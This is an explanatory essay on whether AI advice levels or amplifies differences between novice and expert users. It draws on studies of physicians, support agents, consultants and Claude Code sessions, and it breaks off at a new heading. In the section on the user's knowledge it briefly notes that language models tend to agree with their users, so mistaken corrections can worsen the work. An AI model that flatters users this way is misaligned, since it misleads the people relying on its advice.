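# Who gains and who is harmed when AI advice reaches users of differing expertise

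## How AI advice can help or harm the person who receives it

AI advice is an answer or suggestion that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. For example, an image classifier marks a shadow on an X-ray, or a chatbot proposes a diagnosis, and the person accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion. Psychologists have long studied the same arrangement between people as the "judge–advisor system", in which a "judge" decides and an "advisor" only recommends. Researchers now put an AI in the advisor's place and test whether the judge does better. The results differ from person to person. Some researchers find that AI brings weaker performers closer to stronger ones (levelling), some that it widens the gap (amplifying), and some that a user's experience is a poor predictor of how much they benefit.

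*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the same AI advice can have different effects. An AI classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer, as melanoma. The language model that supplied the explanation wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, a textbook warning sign of melanoma. The explanation was wrong but plausible, because the mole did look abnormal.

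A lay user and a family doctor in front of that screen might use the explanation differently. The lay user has no training in the field and little to check the explanation against, so it may become her reason for believing the label. The doctor has probably formed a view of the mole already and can compare the explanation with it. The study's lead author draws this contrast in an interview with Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The scene is only an illustration, because in the experiments the lay people sorted moles while the doctors named diseases from a much longer list. If the label had been right, believing it would have helped the lay user.

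### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) name four possible outcomes when a person receives AI advice: correct adherence (following right advice), wrong overriding (rejecting right advice), correct overriding (rejecting wrong advice) and wrong adherence (following wrong advice). The lay user who accepts the incorrect melanoma label is an example of wrong adherence, and the doctor who dismisses it is an example of correct overriding.

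Wrong overriding is also called under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency towards wrong adherence, which includes relying on a system when it flags nothing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that users of automated systems both act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A scan that the system leaves unmarked is, in effect, advice that nothing is there. Researchers use the terms somewhat differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call any acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance, while some medical researchers reserve "automation bias" for people who defer almost without exception.

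The four outcomes don't record what the person thought before seeing the advice. Someone who gives the same answer as the AI may have relied on it or may have reached that answer alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to studies that count agreement as reliance. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer once before the advice and once after. They count only the cases in which the first answer differs from the AI's. They add that it matters ethically whether a physician gave up a correct cancer diagnosis because of the AI's advice or would have missed the cancer anyway.

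Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, she is right about nine times in ten when she feels 90% sure. This affects which advice she rejects. A person who feels sure of answers that are often wrong will turn down advice that would have corrected them, and one who doubts answers that are usually right will give them up too easily. (Writers on automation also speak of "trust calibration", the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's reliability.)

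### A model with two possible answers

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Let u be the user's unaided accuracy and p the AI's accuracy, and assume their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the user finds hard. When the two agree, the user keeps her answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

The user is wrong and the AI right in a share (1−u)·p of all cases. She switches to the AI's answer with probability r, and each switch repairs a mistake. She is right and the AI wrong in a share u·(1−p). There she switches with probability w, and each switch spoils a correct answer. So:

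change in accuracy = (1−u)·p·r − u·(1−p)·w

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula, in which r is the "hit rate" and w is the "false alarm rate". With an AI that is right 85% of the time, three users fare as follows.

| User | u | r | w | Mistakes repaired per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled per 100 cases | Change in points | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
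| Novice who yields in 90% of disagreements | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30.6 | 8.1 | +22.5 | 82.5% |
| Expert who yields in 90% of disagreements | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.65 | 12.15 | −4.5 | 85.5% |
| Expert who is selective | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.35 | +3.75 | 93.75% |

The novice and the yielding expert behave the same way but get opposite results. Neither can tell right advice from wrong, so r and w equal the same number, k, and the formula reduces to k·(p − u). A user who follows advice indiscriminately gains if the AI is more accurate than she is and loses if it is less accurate. How often she yields changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Schemmer and colleagues similarly conclude that when nobody can detect the errors, users should always follow the AI if it is better on average and never if it is worse.

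A user who can tell right advice from wrong can gain even from an AI less accurate than she is. Her accuracy improves whenever r/w exceeds the odds that she is right, u/(1−u), divided by the odds that the AI is right, p/(1−p). For the expert, this threshold is 9/5.67, or about 1.6, so she must be more than about 1.6 times as likely to switch to right advice as to wrong advice. The novice's threshold is about 0.26, so she could be more than three times as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice and still become more accurate than she was alone.

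When the AI fails, the novice's accuracy drops from 60% to 6% if she has its advice. Her average accuracy still rises with the advice because the AI fails in only 15% of cases. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors cause, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

Measured values of r and w are well away from the extremes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then again with an AI's answer and its cited sources. When the physicians had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time (r). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched 35.4% of the time (w). Over 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.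 Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, ranging from skin cancer to deepfake videos, and found that people switched much less often, with r at 34% and w at about 20%.

A low w doesn't necessarily mean that a person is good at spotting the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues treat the ability to tell right advice from wrong as separate from the general willingness to take advice. A person who hears that the AI often fails may take less of its advice overall. This lowers both her w and her r, but she may be no better at spotting errors than before. A person's w and r can also change with the circumstances. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

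The model's weakest assumption is that the user and the AI make errors independently, because cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI was wrong in about 20% of the decisions that physicians had first got wrong, but in only 9% of those they had got right. Shared errors turn some disagreements into agreements, which reduces both shares in the formula, (1−u)·p and u·(1−p), by the same amount, c. For a user who follows right and wrong advice equally often, the two reductions cancel, and the rule about p and u still holds. A selective user loses c·(r−w). In the physicians' data c is about 0.02, which would cut the selective expert's gain in the table from 3.75 points to 2.75. The model is rougher still when there are more than two possible answers, because the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong.

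### Who counts as an expert

In the model, expertise is u, a person's command of the particular task, measured by their unaided accuracy. Researchers who study professionals rarely classify them that way. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, 34 of which examined expertise. Experimenters typically distinguished experts from non-experts by years of experience or by level of training, from medical student to subspecialist.

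Job titles and years of practice are easy to collect, and a hospital can use them to decide who should get a tool, but they are only loose guides to u. The primary care doctors whom Xu and colleagues recruited had practiced for six years on average, yet with only a photograph to go on, they ranked the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases. Most of them were close to novices at that task, even though their title would class them as experts. If a comparison by title finds no difference in who gains, the groups may have hardly differed in u.

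Berger and colleagues instead ranked people by their accuracy without AI and split them into low, middle and high thirds. This matches the model directly, but the ranking partly reflects luck. A person whose true accuracy is 70% will often score ten percentage points above or below that on a test of 16 questions. People who land in the bottom third through bad luck will tend to do better the next time with or without AI, and a careless analyst would credit the AI with the improvement. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting people on one set of cases and measuring their gain on another.

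Some researchers classify people by what they do in the session itself. Xu and colleagues label participants "deferential" if they gave no right answer in any case where the AI was wrong. Each lay participant saw only two such cases, so someone who ignores the advice and is right 60% of the time would still miss both, and be labeled deferential, about 16% of the time. Weak performers are more likely to be labeled deferential than strong ones, so a link between deference and low skill is partly built into the definition. The link may still be real, but the definition makes it look stronger than it is.

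In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to anything they knew. Much of what researchers have measured about reliance on AI therefore comes from people with little relevant expertise.

### How researchers measure the effect

In a reader study, participants judge a fixed set of past cases whose correct answers the researchers already know, so the study can yield all four numbers in the formula. *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*, for example, used 20 primary care physicians, 20 nurse practitioners and 1,047 past cases from remote dermatology. The set was enriched, which generally means that it contained more uncommon or difficult conditions than clinicians would see in a clinic. The researchers in a reader study also choose p when they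 choose the cases. Xu and colleagues showed every lay participant ten right predictions and two wrong ones. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the novice in the table would have lost 9 points instead of gaining 22.5.

To measure r and w, researchers need a first answer that the AI has not influenced, and most of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis collect one (a human-first design). Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real decisions people see the AI's answer from the start (AI-first), and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. Switching rates measured in human-first studies may therefore understate how far people follow an AI whose answer they see immediately.

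In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), physicians diagnosed five cases from their own knowledge, then reassessed them with either internet resources alone or the internet and an AI model, assigned at random. A second look can improve an answer by itself, but both groups had one, so the difference between them isolates what the AI added to internet search. That is closer to the choice a working doctor faces than a comparison between AI and no help. Each physician diagnosed only five cases, so readers can conclude little about any single physician.

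Field rollouts allow less of this control. An employer or hospital introduces a tool, and researchers compare results before and after, or between teams that received it at different times. The cases and the stakes are real, but often nobody knows the correct answers, so researchers measure speed, output, or what later happened to the patient. Such studies are also rare in medicine. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues examined, 2 took place in real clinical settings, 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the experimenters controlled, and only 3 used language models.

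Usage logs, which record what people type into a chatbot and what it replies, cover far more people than any experiment. They show which tasks people bring to an AI, but rarely what those people would have answered alone or what they finally decided, so researchers cannot get u, r or w from them. Bengio and colleagues point out that outside researchers also have limited access to these logs.

These differences in method probably explain a good part of the disagreement in the literature. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, reports that in meta-analyses published in 2026, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case.

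### Accuracy with the AI and skill without it

The formula treats u as fixed, but u can change over months of use, and a test taken with the AI's help may not reveal the change. Suppose the selective expert's accuracy alone slips from 90% to 84% because she now practises less. With the AI she still scores 90.9%, slightly above where she began, so her employer would see a small benefit. If the AI is down, or she meets a case it was not built for, she is six percentage points less accurate than she used to be.

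Deskilling is this loss of a skill a person once had, after relying on AI for it. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' detection of tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Never-skilling is the failure to form a skill because the AI did the work through which the person would have learned it. It is harder to detect, since a novice has no earlier peak to compare with. The right comparison is with a similar novice who trained without the AI, with both tested unaided. The novice in the table scores 82.5% with AI from her first day. She could score the same a year later whether or not her own accuracy had stayed at 60%, if she had also become more or less careful about when to defer to the AI.

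## The view that AI advice helps the least expert most

People who hold the levelling view expect AI advice to add most to the work of those who know least about a task. They argue that a model trained on good practitioners' work picks up some of what they do, including habits that nobody has written down, and that its advice passes this on to every user. Beginners get something they lacked, while experts get a version of what they would have done anyway and still have to spend time reading it and deciding whether it is right.

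The formula for tasks with two possible answers leads to the same expectation, at least for users who can't tell right advice from wrong. If such a user yields to the AI in a share k of disagreements, her accuracy with the AI is (1−k)·u + k·p. The gap between a weaker and a stronger user with the same k therefore shrinks to 1−k times its original size. In the worked example, the novice and the yielding expert start 30 points apart and, with k at 0.9, finish 3 points apart.

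The AI's accuracy, p, does not affect the size of that gap. A bad AI narrows the gap as much as a good one does, by making the better users less accurate. A narrower gap therefore shows that people followed the AI, but it is good news only if the weaker users became more accurate.

### Customer support

The best-known workplace evidence comes from the help desk of a large software company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A tool built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. The tool's developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

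Agents received access to the tool one at a time, mostly over the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget capped the number of users. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the tool with colleagues who did not yet.

Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Those in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36% more. Those in the top fifth showed no significant change in speed, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents in their first month on the job resolved about 0.7 more problems an hour with the tool, while those with more than a year of experience had no measurable gain. Agents with the tool who were two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

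Three findings suggest that the tool passed on good agents' practice. After the rollout, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. The tool also cut chat times by about 14% on moderately rare problems and about 10% on the most common ones, possibly because the training data cover rare problems that an individual agent seldom meets. And when the system crashed, agents who had followed its suggestions closely were still faster than before they had the tool. Crashes were rare, so that last estimate is noisy, and it covers only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

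Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the drop in quality among the best agents. The tool's suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have accepted adequate replies to save the effort of writing better ones. These agents followed the tool more over the months, even though it helped them little.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger losses among top-performing customer service agents in an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The agents handle refunds, returns and late deliveries, often in several chats at once, and the company randomly chose which agents received an AI assistant. On average, the assistant made agents faster and raised their customer ratings, but it did not significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

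Agents with the lowest previous ratings improved most. In the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back, so the gap between agents at Alibaba narrowed partly because good agents got worse. When these top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly, which Ni and colleagues read as a sign that it disrupted a routine that had been working. If so, experts can lose more than the time it takes to check a suggestion.

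### Consultants and programmers

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), some with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023 and some without AI. About half did 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders gave answers an average of 4.38 out of 10 for consultants without AI, 5.68 for those with GPT-4, and 5.86 for those who also received a short introduction to prompting.

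All the consultants had first done a similar task without AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that those who scored in the bottom half on that task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%.

These figures are weaker evidence of levelling than they look. They cover only consultants who had the AI and compare each half's scores on an earlier and a later task, so luck on the first task could account for part of the difference. Comparing each half with consultants of the same rank who worked without AI would correct for that luck.

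The final scores were more spread out with AI than without it. Their standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with it, and 0.52 with AI and the introduction to prompting. One possible explanation is that the consultants' earlier skill mattered less with AI, while differences in how well they worked with it mattered more.

The other consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but details in the interview notes, which GPT-4 tended to miss, pointed to a different one. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% with AI and 60% with AI plus the introduction to prompting. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI wrote more coherent and persuasive recommendations than those without.

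If GPT-4's answer was always wrong, these figures imply that about 16% of the consultants who would have been right alone gave up the right answer. In the group given the introduction, the share was about 29%. The researchers had picked a task that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance, so the result doesn't measure how often consultants run into such tasks. They also note that a new model can succeed at a task that earlier ones failed. The 31% and 11% come from the shoe tasks, so we can't tell from them whether weaker or stronger consultants were easier to mislead on the brand case.

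*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each firm gave a random subset of its software developers an assistant that suggests code completions. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

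The version in *Management Science*, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, adds that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it. An employer offering the tool would therefore see larger gains among juniors as a group, even if it helped every user equally, because more of them would use it. The number of completed tasks is a weak measure of code quality.

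METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers working on large software projects they already knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.

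The slowdown in METR's 2025 trial fits the idea that experts have little to gain from AI and a lot to check, but the trial had no novices for comparison. The result also already seems out of date, so it shouldn't be treated as a lasting fact about experts. In February 2026 METR published newer data in which developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included a small slowdown. METR called these data weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and so kept those tasks out of the experiment. METR judged that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

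### Medical images

Medicine allows a cleaner test, because researchers can give the same cases to readers with very different training and check their answers. A team led by Severin Schramm at the Technical University of Munich did this with brain MRI scans in a study published in *Radiology* in May 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, the readers were four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal training in radiology. Each reader described 40 scans in writing and named three possible diagnoses for each. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on the description, and the reader could revise the list.

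With the AI, the share of cases in which the neurology and neurosurgery residents included the right diagnosis rose from 43.2% to 62.6%. It rose from 59.6% to 74.4% for radiology residents and from 83.1% to 87.5% for neuroradiologists, whose gain was not statistically significant.

GPT-4.1 worked only from the reader's written description, so the quality of its advice depended on the reader. GPT-4.1 and two other models were 79% to 84% accurate when given the neuroradiologists' descriptions, but only 63% to 67% accurate with descriptions from residents who had no radiology training. More expert readers therefore got better advice, which works against levelling. The least trained residents still gained most because they started so low, but even with the AI they were 20 points below the neuroradiologists working alone.

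Software that analyses the image itself doesn't have this weakness. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 readers on detecting pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and can make it collapse. They read 125 chest X-rays alone, then read them again a month later with software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers scored them by AUC, the probability that a reader rates a random X-ray with the condition as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

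The software alone scored 0.965. With its help, junior radiographers, who take X-rays and had less than a year of experience, improved from 0.607 to 0.837, and board-certified radiologists improved from 0.908 to 0.933. Ho and colleagues tested the difference in benefit directly and found that juniors gained significantly more than seniors (p = 0.03). Few imaging studies of levelling run that test, so this one is more useful than its size suggests. But each group had only three readers, all from one hospital. Everyone also did the unaided round first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

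In *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), 34 clinicians assessed difficult cases of possible skin cancer with and without a model trained on skin images. With the model, non-experts' accuracy rose from 45% to 59%, above the 55% that experts managed alone. Yan and colleagues call this a profound "skill-leveling" effect, but the experts improved too, from 55% to 65%, so the gap only narrowed from 10 points to 6. With so few clinicians, a 4-point change could easily be chance.

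*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviews research on AI that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists usually gained most, mainly by missing fewer fractures, though they didn't fully catch up with experts. Experienced radiologists gained little accuracy, but the AI sometimes made them faster or more consistent.

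AI's performance also varied by body part. It did well on hips and limbs, but it detected fewer neck and spine fractures than experienced radiologists did, and less consistently. A novice who trusts it on a neck X-ray has much less to gain. The review is narrative, with no pooled estimates or formal scores for study quality, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for the size of any effect.

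### Places short of specialists

Levelling matters most where no specialist is available. Supporters argue that many patients would otherwise see a generalist without AI, so it does not matter whether a generalist with AI can match a specialist. Ho and colleagues note that radiographers and new doctors are often the first to see an urgent chest X-ray. Glinkowski and colleagues think the case for fracture software is strongest in busy departments staffed mainly by less experienced readers.

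Yan and colleagues tested something close to this situation with 30 general practitioners and photographs covering 98 skin conditions. With the AI, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their first three in 48.2% of cases, up from 26.6%. The share of appropriate treatment plans rose from 50.4% to 59.2%, and the share of potentially harmful ones fell from 40.0% to 34.1%. The improvement is useful, but about a third of the plans were still potentially harmful. Diagnosis improved much more than treatment, presumably because a doctor who learns the name of an unfamiliar disease may still not know how to manage it.

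Those consultations were simulated, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a study of an AI tool across 39,849 real visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, did the study with OpenAI, whose model the tool used. The tool read clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who said they had recovered didn't differ significantly between the groups.

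The study supports the access argument, because ordinary clinicians made fewer mistakes with the tool under ordinary working conditions. It does not directly show levelling, because it mainly compares clinicians who had the tool with those who did not, rather than weaker clinicians with stronger ones. A tool that helped every clinician equally would be just as useful in a clinic with no specialist.

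The Munich study suggests one limit to the access argument. If an AI depends on the user's description of a case, its advice will tend to be worst where users have the least training. Tools that read the image directly, or that check notes the clinician has to write anyway, may work better in these places than a chatbot that relies on the user to ask a good question.

### How much of the narrowing is real

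Some of the evidence that AI advice helps the least expert most comes from comparing juniors in some studies with seniors in others, which is unreliable. For example, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of AI that looks for lung nodules (small spots that can be early cancers) on CT scans. With AI, junior readers found an extra 17.4% of the nodules and senior readers an extra 11%.

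The junior figure comes from three studies and the senior figure from only one. The definition of junior also varied between studies. One included a reader with five years of experience, and another reported a single average for readers with two, six and eight years. Singh and colleagues warn against taking the difference as evidence that juniors benefit more. The one study that had both groups read the same scans offers a more informative comparison. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the less experienced readers in that study gained more, but there were only three readers in each group.

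Ceiling effects are a problem even within a single study. A reader who is right 83% of the time can gain at most 17 percentage points, while one who is right 43% of the time can gain 57. One way to adjust for this is to calculate how much of the gap to a perfect score the AI closed. The table shows this share for four sources, with all scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The figures from Zhao and colleagues are for sensitivity, the share of real cancers that readers detected, pooled across studies.

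| Source | Readers | Alone | With AI | Gain in points | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie (brain MRI) | Residents without radiology training | 43.2 | 62.6 | 19.4 | 34% |
| | Radiology residents | 59.6 | 74.4 | 14.7 | 36% |
| | Neuroradiologists | 83.1 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 26% |
| Ho and colleagues (pneumothorax, AUC) | Junior radiographers | 60.7 | 83.7 | 23.0 | 59% |
| | Junior radiology residents | 77.7 | 86.4 | 8.7 | 39% |
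| | Board-certified radiologists | 90.8 | 93.3 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Yan and colleagues (skin cancer) | Non-experts | 45 | 59 | 14 | 25% |
| | Experts | 55 | 65 | 10 | 22% |
| Zhao and colleagues (cancer imaging) | Under 5 years' experience | 62 | 77 | 15 | 39% |
| | 10 years or more | 77 | 85 | 8 | 35% |

On this measure, most of the levelling disappears outside the pneumothorax study. Experienced readers removed nearly as large a share of their errors as beginners did, and beginners gained more points mainly because they had more errors to remove. The AI seems to have helped beginners more in the pneumothorax study, where the software was better than almost everyone and the junior radiographers started not far above chance.

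Zhao and colleagues also report specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared. Both groups started at 88%, so neither had more room to improve. The less experienced readers rose to 91% and the most experienced to 93%. The margins of error overlap widely, so these figures don't show that experts gained more, but they don't support the idea that AI narrows the gap either.

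Noisy baselines can mislead researchers who rank people by an earlier score, as in the BCG comparison. The customer-support studies provide stronger evidence. At Alibaba, the assistant was assigned at random, so within each fifth of the rankings, agents with and without it had been equally lucky on average in their earlier ratings, and comparing the two groups cancels out that luck. A ceiling effect could hide an improvement among the best agents, but it couldn't explain why more of their customers came back with the same problem.

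The software company's rollout wasn't random in this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged each agent's skill ranking over three months to reduce the noise, then checked whether output fell among the strongest third of agents after the tool arrived. Output rose in all three thirds, so luck can't be the whole explanation, though it could still have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Their results by time in the job are more convincing on this point, because an agent's start date doesn't depend on a lucky month.

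Most imaging studies also avoid the problem, because they group readers by training instead of by test score. But training tracks skill less closely than a test score does. In a 2024 study of 140 radiologists, Yu, Moehring and colleagues found that neither experience nor low unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained from AI advice.

Supporters of the levelling view argued from the start that experts have little room to improve, so finding a ceiling confirms that part of their argument. A hospital with one licence should consider how many diagnoses the tool will correct rather than what share of each reader's errors it removes. On cases like those in the Munich study, giving GPT-4.1 to a neurology resident would add about 19 correct diagnoses per 100 scans, while giving it to a neuroradiologist would add about 4.

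This answer depends on the AI being more accurate than the novice at the task. The hospital can check that in advance for a narrow tool such as pneumothorax software. Checking a general-purpose assistant is much harder because people use it for many different tasks. The BCG consultants, for example, had no obvious sign that GPT-4 would handle the shoe launch well and the brand case badly.

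## The view that AI advice rewards those who already know the subject

People who hold the amplifying view expect AI to add most to the work of those who already understand the task. They accept that a beginner gains when the question is clear and the AI's answer is good, as in many of the customer-support chats. But much work requires people to decide what to ask for, judge the result, and say what should change, and knowing the subject helps with all three.

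### Where the user's knowledge enters

In *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025), Tao An calls these contributions problem definition, quality evaluation and iterative refinement. In an example from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an accountant who has never used the programming language Python asks an AI for a Python script that matches two sets of financial records.

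She can list the exact rules the script must enforce, while a novice would ask for "a script that reconciles the accounts" and leave the AI to guess them. When the script mishandles an unusual entry at the end of the month, she notices and can name the rule that failed. The novice sees only that the script ran without an error message or, at best, that the total looks wrong. Language models also tend to agree with their users, as An points out, so a well-informed correction improves the work and a mistaken one can make it worse.

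An's own evidence is limited. He watched ten to twenty colleagues at a Beijing software company use AI tools, kept informal notes, and treats his observations as a source of hypotheses.

The three contributions matter less when an AI suggests a single answer. A radiographer using pneumothorax software doesn't have to pose the problem, because the X-ray is already on the screen. She also has only a few marks to judge. The contributions matter more with an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps. In a typical session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user writes about four prompts, and each one sets off about ten actions. The user has few chances to correct the agent, and each action builds on earlier ones.

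Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and the user catches and fixes a share c of those mistakes. The probability of completing a task of n steps correctly is then (1 − e·(1 − c))ⁿ. The table compares a novice who catches 20% of mistakes with an expert who catches 80%.

| Wrong turns per step | Steps | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Gap in points |
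|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| 5% | 20 | 44% | 82% | 38 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 92% | 98% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 45% | 82% | 37 |

The same difference in checking hardly matters for one suggestion but has a large effect over 20 steps. An AI that makes a tenth as many mistakes nearly closes the gap, but the gap returns if people give it tasks ten times as long. The arithmetic leaves out mistakes that the agent fixes itself and assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

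### Evidence from 400,000 coding sessions

The largest body of evidence for the amplifying view is Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she tended to correct Claude or the reverse. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, and the accountant would count as an expert. This rating is close to u in the formula, although nobody measured users' accuracy without AI.

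Claude also judged whether each user had achieved their goal. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions at the intermediate level or above. 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of the others achieved at least partial success.

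Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated failed attempts, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. The rate of verified success in these sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. But experts ran into trouble less often, and Anthropic estimates that their troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices', so the two groups were stuck on rather different problems.

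Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, with little more between intermediate and expert. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit. Occupation also made little difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but this may be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as verification.

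The managers' result suggests that, more generally, the expertise rating may partly measure the success it is supposed to predict, because Anthropic inferred both from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also provide the evidence needed to count the session as verified. A user whom Claude keeps correcting looks like a novice, but Claude may be correcting them because the session is going badly for some other reason.

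The looser measure avoids the problem with tests because it doesn't require firm evidence. Novices still did worse on it, with 23% of their sessions failing outright compared with 8–9% for intermediates and experts. It doesn't solve the problem with corrections, but researchers could avoid that problem by rating expertise from the user's first message alone, or from her earlier sessions.

The data are also observational. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group, which rules out some other explanations. Without controls, each prompt in an expert session set off 2.4 times as many actions and 5.3 times as much text as one in a novice session. With similar controls, each level of expertise was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more text, which compounds to only about 1.4 and 1.6 times as much over the whole scale.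 Controlling for other differences between experts and novices, which Anthropic didn't measure, could shrink the gap in success as well.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that AI amplifies differences. People who know more usually do better with or without AI, and Anthropic has no sessions without it to compare. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time with Claude Code might have had almost no chance alone, so the tool may have brought her closer to the expert. The figures for occupation suggest something like this. Many lawyers and managers presumably couldn't have written the code themselves, yet with Claude Code they did nearly as well as people in software jobs. Claude Code seems to have made programming skill matter less, though users who understood the problem better still had more success.

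### Finishing the task and understanding it

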